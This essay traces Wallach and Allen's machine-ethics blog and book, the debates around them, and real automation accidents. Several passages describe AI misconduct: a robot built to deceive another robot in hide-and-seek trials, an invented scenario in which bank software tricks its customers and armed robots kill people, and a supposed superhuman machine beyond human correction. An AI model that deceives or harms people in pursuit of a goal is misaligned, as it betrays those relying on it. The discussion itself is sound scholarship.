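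Robots can also influence people simply by being in the room. On 15 November 2008 Wallach and Allen reported an experiment in Brian Scassellati's laboratory at Yale, in which a robot called Nico told people to move books. Some participants met Nico in person and others saw it on a screen. Both groups responded to its instructions, but those in the same room were more likely to obey when it told them to throw books into a bin. Wallach and Allen found it "rather disturbing" that anyone obeyed. Participants may have assumed that the experimenters wanted the books thrown away, so the result does not show that people would follow a harmful order. But if the difference between the groups holds outside the laboratory, a robot at the bedside that mistakenly tells a patient to take a second dose may be more dangerous than the same program on a tablet.

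Publicity may add to a robot's authority. In September 2010 Wallach and Allen posted an account of 20 hide-and-seek trials by Arkin and Alan Wagner. In these trials, one robot knocked over markers on the way to one hiding place and then hid in another. This fooled the robot looking for it in 75% of the trials. The other trials failed because the hiding robot did not knock over the right markers. In Berlin later that month, Wallach and Allen discussed with Arkin whether the press coverage was making people think robots were much more sophisticated than they were.

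Even a robot that behaves well can do harm by taking a person's place. On 21 September 2009 Wallach and Allen recommended a paper on robot nannies by Noel and Amanda Sharkey. The Sharkeys discussed privacy, deception, accountability and whether a robot may restrain a child, but worried most about the emotional wellbeing of children left in a robot's care. Noel Sharkey had described some of the evidence in *Science*. Infant monkeys that could form attachments only to inanimate surrogates developed severe social problems, and nobody can run the equivalent experiment on children. Most children in short trials had preferred a robot to a teddy bear, but such trials are little evidence of how years with a robot would affect them.

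The monkey studies are most relevant to a child who has almost no human company, and much less relevant to one who plays with a robot for an hour. In an article that Wallach and Allen posted in October 2011, Yvette Pearson and Jason Borenstein argued that robots could give children with impairments more chances to play and help human carers understand these children. Much of a robot's effect on a child therefore depends on how long they spend together and who else is there. A robot with more moral sensitivity would still not be a parent, and it might lead some parents to stay away longer.

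### The predicted catastrophe and the South African cannon

In the introduction to their book, Wallach and Allen predicted that "within the next few years" a computer system acting without human oversight would cause a catastrophe. They thought it would provoke as broad a range of political responses as the attacks of 11 September 2001, even if it killed fewer people. To show that the danger was already present, they cited an October 2007 accident in which a South African army "semiautonomous robotic cannon" killed nine soldiers and wounded 14. They added that early reports conflicted over whether the software or the hardware had failed.

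The official inquiries had answered that question months before the book came out. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), the twin-barrelled anti-aircraft gun was one of eight in a line, 20 metres apart, on the first day of live firing in the exercise. Technicians had just finished repairing it when it fired an eighth-of-a-second burst. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reported on 25 January that a military board and the police had both blamed a mechanical fault and ruled out software and human negligence. The connection between a selector lever for the hand motor and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Semono, who covered the same announcement, added that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country. Both journalists reported 15 injured.

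Outsiders could not check these findings against the full report. A ministry spokesman told the Mail & Guardian that its release was unlikely, and in Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* an opposition politician was still demanding it from a later minister. But the official findings do not support the idea that a computer's decision killed the soldiers, and Wallach and Allen should have mentioned them. In the "6 Ways" article, posted more than eight months after the announcement, they wrote only that the cannon "went haywire".

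Wallach and Allen invented a catastrophe, set on Monday 23 July 2012. A bank's trading program emails a quarter of its customers advice to buy oil futures, so that it can profit by betting with the other customers that the price will fall. The price of oil soars. Software running New Jersey's power grid switches to coal to save money, an overworked generator explodes, and half the East Coast loses electricity. Airport security software treats the blackout as a possible terrorist attack and flags five passengers on one flight, and somebody fires shots at the gate. As airlines hurry to land their planes, two collide near Chicago, killing 157 people on board and seven on the ground. On the Mexican border, robotic machine guns on red alert kill three Americans returning from an off-road trip. The bank's scheme results from many principles that are each sound, and the airport's program cannot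 take into account the harm it does to travellers.

### The flash crash and the errant trades

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was the first real event to resemble the start of this story. CNN Money (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion in market value. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their joint findings about five months later.

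The regulators traced the trigger to a mutual fund company that wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. According to their account, in extracts printed by TraderPlanet, the company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts at 2:32 p.m. These contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, were worth about $4.1 billion. The trader chose a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The trader could also have sold the contracts in one block or managed the sale personally.

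This rule became dangerous when volume rose. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next, and if 100,000 did, it would try to sell 9,000. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and then began passing them back and forth. This raised the volume without adding lasting buyers, so the program sold faster. The trouble spread to individual shares, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from the shares' values moments earlier, including some at a penny and others at $100,000.

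At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased and the price began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51. The safeguard was a fixed rule that took no account of anyone's interests. A price limit in the selling program would probably have helped too, and neither measure requires functional morality.

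Wallach and Allen did not mention the crash in their surviving posts from that month. On 31 August they noted a radio programme about it that included an interview with Allen. On 1 November Wallach and Allen (2010) quoted a newspaper story that blamed the crash on "a single algorithm". That explanation is too simple, because by 2:45 the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts, while all the investors reducing their positions had sold about 80,000 net, and fears about European debt had already unsettled the market.

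The newspaper story was mainly about two Norwegians who worked out how an American broker's trading program would react to certain trades and used this to move share prices. A court gave them suspended prison sentences and fined them roughly what they had earned. One man's lawyer had argued that they were not responsible for "what the computer did". Wallach and Allen had discussed the worry that people would hand responsibility over to machines, but the court held the two traders responsible.

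On 1 August 2012, nine days after the date in Wallach and Allen's story, another trading program went wrong. According to Baumann's *Too Fast to Fail* (2015), it sent orders in batches of 100 shares for nearly 150 financial products, and within three minutes trading volume had more than doubled from the previous week's level. Wallach and Allen quoted a newspaper report the next day without comment. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the broker Knight Capital had failed to install new software on one of its eight servers, where an obsolete program then sent out the orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Better checks before the market opened, or a cap on the firm's total orders, could have prevented most of the loss.

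The financial part of the prediction was fairly accurate. Programs traded faster than people could supervise them, rules that seemed reasonable on their own worked badly together, and the losses were enormous. But the two accidents killed nobody and did not spread to power stations, airports or weapons, and the political response was nothing like the one that followed 11 September. The fictional bank's software cheated the bank's own customers because nobody had programmed it to consider whether that was wrong, and neither real program did this. Wallach and Allen allowed that they might prove "poor prophets of disaster" and said they told the story to show why work on moral machines should begin at once, but the real accidents are a better reason for limits and testing.

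## Its place among early approaches to ethics and AI

Building moral capacities into machines was one of several approaches to the ethics of AI when Wallach and Allen were blogging. They also reported on roboethics, arms control, and concern about AI that might one day surpass human abilities.

### Roboethics

On 23 November 2009 Wallach and Allen posted part of an interview with Gianmarco Veruggio and Fiorella Operto of the School of Robotics in Genoa. Veruggio said that roboethics was the ethics of the people behind a robot, not an "ethical chip" in its hardware or ethical behaviour in its software. Operto added that computer ethics and bioethics had already dealt with many of the problems, including accountability, discrimination and people's emotional bonds with machines.

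The great advantage of roboethics is that people can practise it at once. They don't need a theory of artificial morality to ask whether a company should sell a care robot that lectures its owner and lets a relative watch her. On 1 November Wallach and Allen had posted the blurb of *Ethics and Robotics*, a collection edited by Rafael Capurro and Michael Nagenborg. According to the blurb, questions about how people interact with robots were "practically more important" than the possibility of creating moral machines, a claim Wallach and Allen did not dispute.

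Roboethics also keeps responsibility with people. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, an online discussion of a column he had written for *The New York Times*, Allen reproduced several pages of the book on this subject. He and Wallach had predicted that companies might promote an independent legal status for intelligent machines, like that of corporations, to limit their own obligations. But they denied that calling a machine a moral agent would excuse its makers. Someone who hires a contract killer cannot plead that the killer should have applied his own ethical standards. The comparison shows that responsibility can be shared, but the client intends a death, while a manufacturer whose robot injures a patient usually intended no harm. A court then has the harder job of deciding what the firm should have foreseen.

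The computer scientist Joanna Bryson told Allen that a human should always be legally and morally responsible for what a robot does. She pointed him to a set of principles for robotics from a British research council. Allen had not heard of them and was unimpressed. One principle was that robots are products whose makers should ensure they are safe. Allen replied that the same is true of toasters, and he did not see how this addressed anyone's concerns.

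Rules for people can still create a need for machine ethics. On 30 July 2009 Wallach and Allen posted three laws that David Woods and Robin Murphy had proposed to replace Asimov's. The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the system of humans and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people as appropriate for their roles, and the third requires it to have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly. To obey the second law, a rescue robot would have to tell a firefighter from a bystander and determine whose orders to follow if they disagreed. Designers could accept every duty on Veruggio's list and still conclude that such a robot needed some moral sensitivity of its own.

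### Arms control

Like Wallach and Allen, Robert Sparrow of the arms control committee thought that soldiers could not oversee large numbers of robots. The robots would therefore need to be moral agents. Sparrow strongly doubted that anyone would build such agents before the weapons went into service, so he called for a ban.

His argument holds even if moral machines are possible, as long as they arrive too late. Governments could also lift a ban if the technology improves. The main difficulty is enforcing one, because an aircraft that waits for a person's approval before firing may look exactly like one that does not and differ only in its software.

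Allen usually doubted that bans would work, but he made an exception for weapons. In a column that he and Wallach quoted on 6 January 2012, he wrote that prohibitionists might succeed in some areas ("robot arms control, anyone?"). He did not believe they could keep increasingly autonomous robots out of homes, public spaces and the care of the elderly. The exception is reasonable because governments are the main buyers of advanced weapons and already sign treaties about them, while household robots may have millions of buyers who want help with chores.

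Allen also objected to the British principles because they allowed people to design robots for killing "in the interests of national security". He wrote that once governments had such robots, there would be little point in forbidding anyone to design them for private use, and that their deployment would need regulating instead.

### Superhuman AI and the Asilomar meeting

Some writers expected a much bigger change. If people built a machine better than themselves at designing machines, it could design a better one, and so on. The result might be an "intelligence explosion", or singularity, that left humans far behind. People might be unable to correct such a machine once it was running, so they would have to make it benevolent beforehand. Even someone who thinks this unlikely has a reason to want research on it, because the work might take decades and nobody knows how much warning there would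 be.

Wallach and Allen were receptive to these ideas. On 27 January 2009 they recommended a "very thoughtful piece" by Michael Anissimov, who was disturbed that a growing group of people expected AI within a few decades but thought that programming it to be benevolent was trivial or already solved. He also rejected the idea that humans would merge with AI as soon as it appeared and ensure a good outcome. On 8 September Wallach and Allen reposted, without comment, a job advertisement from Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied global catastrophic risks.

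In March Wallach and Allen (2010) quoted an article about a survey of experts on human-level AI. Even the most pessimistic experts gave at least a 10% chance that researchers would reach some of the milestones within a few decades. On 5 November Wallach and Allen called a paper by David Chalmers perhaps the most comprehensive treatment of the singularity by a philosopher so far. They thought their readers would be most interested in the part about improving the chances of a good outcome.

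Anissimov's complaint about people who think benevolence is easy to program could have come from *Moral Machines*. He and Allen disagreed mostly about timing. Allen was sceptical about the singularity and confined himself to the next five to ten years. He recalled a meeting at which applied ethicists regretted having overlooked the problems of implanting many embryos at once because they had all been thinking about human cloning. Those problems became notorious when a woman had octuplets. The story is a good warning against neglecting the present, although ethicists who think only about the present can also be unprepared. Allen agreed that people should collectively think about both the present and the future.

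In July 2009 *The New York Times* reported on its front page that a group of scientists had met in February to discuss the social challenges of AI. The meeting took place at Asilomar in California, the site of a famous 1975 meeting on genetics. A post on the blog on 27 July described it as "quite confusing" that the newspaper had given such prominence to a story with no immediate news in it. One participant in the meeting, Tom Mitchell, who led the NELL project, had arrived optimistic about the future of AI. He said afterwards that he wanted to be more outspoken, particularly about the vast amounts of data that others were collecting on people's private lives.

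The next day Wallach and Allen posted the names of the 25 people on the panel, which Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman chaired for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. One of its three groups dealt with ethical and legal challenges. The post's writer found it interesting that nobody from the machine ethics community had attended. Leading AI researchers had discussed the ethics of their field without Wallach and Allen, whose book *Moral Machines* had come out three months before the meeting.

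The two communities met later. In Carnegie Council's *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity, with Wendell Wallach* (2024), Wallach recalled a conference at which three or four of the 89 participants were actively involved in ethics. With a grant that came out of that conference, he ran three workshops with Selman, Gary Marchant and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Many participants knew one another's names but not one another's work. The computer scientists proposed "value alignment", roughly the project of making an AI system's goals fit human values. Wallach said this idea sidelined the philosophers for a while, until people working on practical projects found they might need ethics after all.

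### Three criticisms of the book

Machine ethics also had critics who accepted most of its aims. A reviewer for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* thought the book's general framework was excellent but made three criticisms of it.

The reviewer first objected that the word "(ro)bots" covers too much. Wallach and Allen had illustrated the need for moral machines with the American power blackout of 2003, when control systems shut down power plants and left people almost no time to intervene. They also counted programs that collect personal data from the web as (ro)bots. A company doesn't have to run those programs without supervision, but grouping them with the power grid makes them seem equally urgent. The reviewer added that it should be easier to make software respect privacy than to make robots do so, because programmers can label records and log every access to them.

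In his column, Allen pointed out that banks and retailers already relied on software for tasks such as card purchases and stock control. That is a good reason to include software in machine ethics, but it does not answer the point about urgency. The trading programs in the flash crash had no bodies, yet they acted too fast for anyone to supervise. It would be better to divide machines by whether they leave people time to intervene than by whether they have bodies.

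The second criticism was that the book's emphasis on autonomy draws attention away from safer designs. Engineers can keep machines apart from people, as they do with lifts. The reviewer called lifts "robot" trains that have no trolley problems because their shafts keep people off the track. Engineers can also leave a person in control, as with a surgical robot that steadies and refines the surgeon's movements but does not decide where to cut.

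Allen answered a similar objection from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who had asked why machines needed more than operational morality if people continued to supervise them. Allen replied that a passenger is the obvious person to supervise a driverless car, but a delivery vehicle with nobody on board has no obvious supervisor, and competition may drive out firms that pay for one. This forecast is plausible, but a government could prevent that outcome by requiring every firm to employ supervisors.

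Deborah Johnson, who writes on computer ethics, asked why Wallach and Allen concentrated on autonomy at all, when people and machines work together and people usually set the machines' roles. They answered about half a dozen criticisms in a chapter for the 2011 anthology *Robot Ethics*. In a 2022 Carnegie Council conversation, Allen said that they had already addressed the others in some way in their own book, but not hers.

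Finally, the reviewer saw little reason to model machines on human morality. A robot with one job may need only the rules for that job. Arkin's robots, for example, would need only the laws of war. In human ethics, moral agents are also equals, but robots are expendable and cannot plead self-defence. Dogs might be a better model, because people trust them to follow some rules while their owners remain responsible for them.

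The reviewer thought that what engineers build should depend partly on how responsibility is assigned. Lorries increasingly carried data recorders, but few private cars did. A fleet's owner may want evidence of how its drivers behave, while private motorists have little reason to install a device that could be used against them in court. So engineers cannot decide what a good recorder is without considering who owns the vehicle and who would be held responsible for a crash.

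By the time of his column, Allen had largely accepted this way of thinking. He acknowledged the complaint that he and Wallach had tried to build capacities into machines while paying too little attention to the larger systems around them. He also used the same example, warning that a recorder in a driverless car would upset privacy advocates.

Allen kept more of the human model. The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy told him that machines needed to respond to subtly different situations as a wise person would, and that no set of rules could tell them how. Allen agreed that no general principle settles every conflict between rules of thumb, but he thought it an open question how far a rule-bound machine could get. The best programs for the board game Go then played at the level of advanced amateurs, which was far from useless. AlphaGo later beat the master Lee Sedol. Allen noted in 2022 that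 its programmers had supplied the rules and that it had learned which moves tended to win. AlphaGo is an encouraging example for hybrid systems in general, but people facing a moral dilemma often disagree about what counts as success, which is settled in Go.

### Does talk of moral machines overreach?

In the column Allen also asked whether talk of artificial moral agents went too far, since it might dehumanise people, reduce their autonomy and make wars easier to start. He took these worries seriously but thought that people had oversold such pessimism about technology for centuries. He wanted philosophers and engineers to work out what they could reasonably do in a "middle space" of machines that are somewhat autonomous and partly sensitive to ethics.

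Coeckelbergh saw a particular danger in that middle space, where people might trust a machine that appeared moral and rely on it for judgements it could not make. Allen conceded that some people would be misled but expected less trouble from this than Coeckelbergh did. He added that even fairly simple machines would not always do worse than people, and cited software for choosing treatments for patients who could not speak for themselves. But good average results do not remove Coeckelbergh's worry, because a doctor who has seen the software choose well in 50 ordinary cases may be less likely to question it in a case it was not designed for.

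### A small field and its readers

The blog helped connect the few people working on these questions. In April 2009 Wallach and Allen announced an issue of the magazine *Philosophy Now* on machine morality, with Wallach as guest editor. The contributors included the Andersons; James Moor, who distinguished four kinds of ethical robots; and Thomas Powers, who considered how a computer might process Kant's moral imperative. The same month they listed the contents of an engineering magazine's issue on lethal robots, which included articles by Sparrow on arms control and Arkin on ethical robots in warfare.

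Moor and Powers were also due to discuss *Moral Machines* with Wallach and Allen at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in San Francisco on 2 April 2010. The programme Wallach and Allen posted listed John Sullins as chair and Coeckelbergh, Carson Reynolds and Robin Zebrowski as the other commentators. The same names recur elsewhere because the field was small. Sullins and Coeckelbergh then wrote for the special issue of *Ethics and Information Technology* whose call for papers had appeared on the blog the previous year, and both joined the discussion of Allen's column.

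The special issue contained eight articles and three reviews of *Moral Machines*. Its introduction presents machine ethics as a test of moral philosophy, arguing that if researchers cannot turn a theory into specifications and eventually a working machine, they have strong reason to think it false, or at least unworkable. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because a theory may correctly describe what makes actions right even if nobody can calculate the answer in time to act on it. Allen similarly wrote, in two sentences that editors cut from his column, that the main role of ethical theories might be to help people evaluate actions afterwards.

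Some researchers and other readers followed the blog and wrote in. Luís Moniz Pereira sent links to his papers on programming moral judgements, Roger F. Gay drew attention to the congressional hearing on drones, and the Andersons published their rebuttal on the blog. These examples don't show how many people read the blog or whether it changed anyone's research.

There is better evidence of the book's influence. *Nature* reviewed it, and Wallach said in 2024 that others had cited the book very often. It also reached people working on alignment. When the Future of Life Institute interviewed Wallach for its AI Alignment Podcast, the host asked about his path through machine ethics and the programme notes listed *Moral Machines*.

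But some developers ignored its main recommendation. In 2021 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI put online a program called Delphi, which produced moral verdicts on situations that users typed in. They had trained it partly on people's moral judgements. According to Allen, they rejected a top-down approach and never considered a hybrid. Delphi labelled mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong, but rated genocide as acceptable if it would save a certain number of people. Allen also got it to label putting such a system on the internet as unacceptable. Wallach asked some of the better-known people in machine ethics whether the developers had consulted them, and all said no.

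### What Wallach and Allen came to think

By 2022 both men were more interested in how people and machines work together than in giving machines moral judgement. Allen had come to think that machines remained "fundamentally dumb" and that people did most of the adapting, often without noticing. He described a friend who played an online game in which a program guessed what she was drawing. She thought the program improved as she played, but it was not learning during the game. It showed her drawings it had recognised, and she had begun to draw like them.

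Adapting in this way can hide a machine's faults from the people who depend on it. Allen and his colleague Brett Karlan therefore wanted everyone from designers to users to have a kind of wisdom, meaning an understanding of the limits of their own knowledge. Allen suggested that drivers of partly automated cars could use simulators, as pilots do, to practise for situations where the software was likely to fail. He still thought building better machines was a large part of the task.

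In the 2024 Carnegie Council interview, Wallach said he was happiest that the book's account of human morality had gone beyond rational thinking to consider emotions, empathy and social life. Researchers had tested language models on basic ethical decisions, the kind a high-school student could make, and he thought the results were too mixed for anyone to rely on a model without human review.

He was speaking of GPT-4 and its competitors, which newer models have since overtaken. Tests of this kind also may not settle the matter. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. Most focused on whether a model's answers matched human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios. Functional morality requires a model to notice moral problems that nobody has pointed out to it, and a model could do well on these evaluations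 without being able to do that.

Later in 2024 Wallach gave a lecture subtitled "From Moral Machine to Extensive Regulation". In the abstract, on Robophilosophy's *Keynote by Wendell Wallach*, he predicted that AI would not soon make "even satisfactory choices" in complex situations where values conflict and information is inadequate. He called for scientific humility and a vast infrastructure to ensure safety. This brought him much closer to the advocates of roboethics and arms control, who had wanted to regulate people and their machines from the start.
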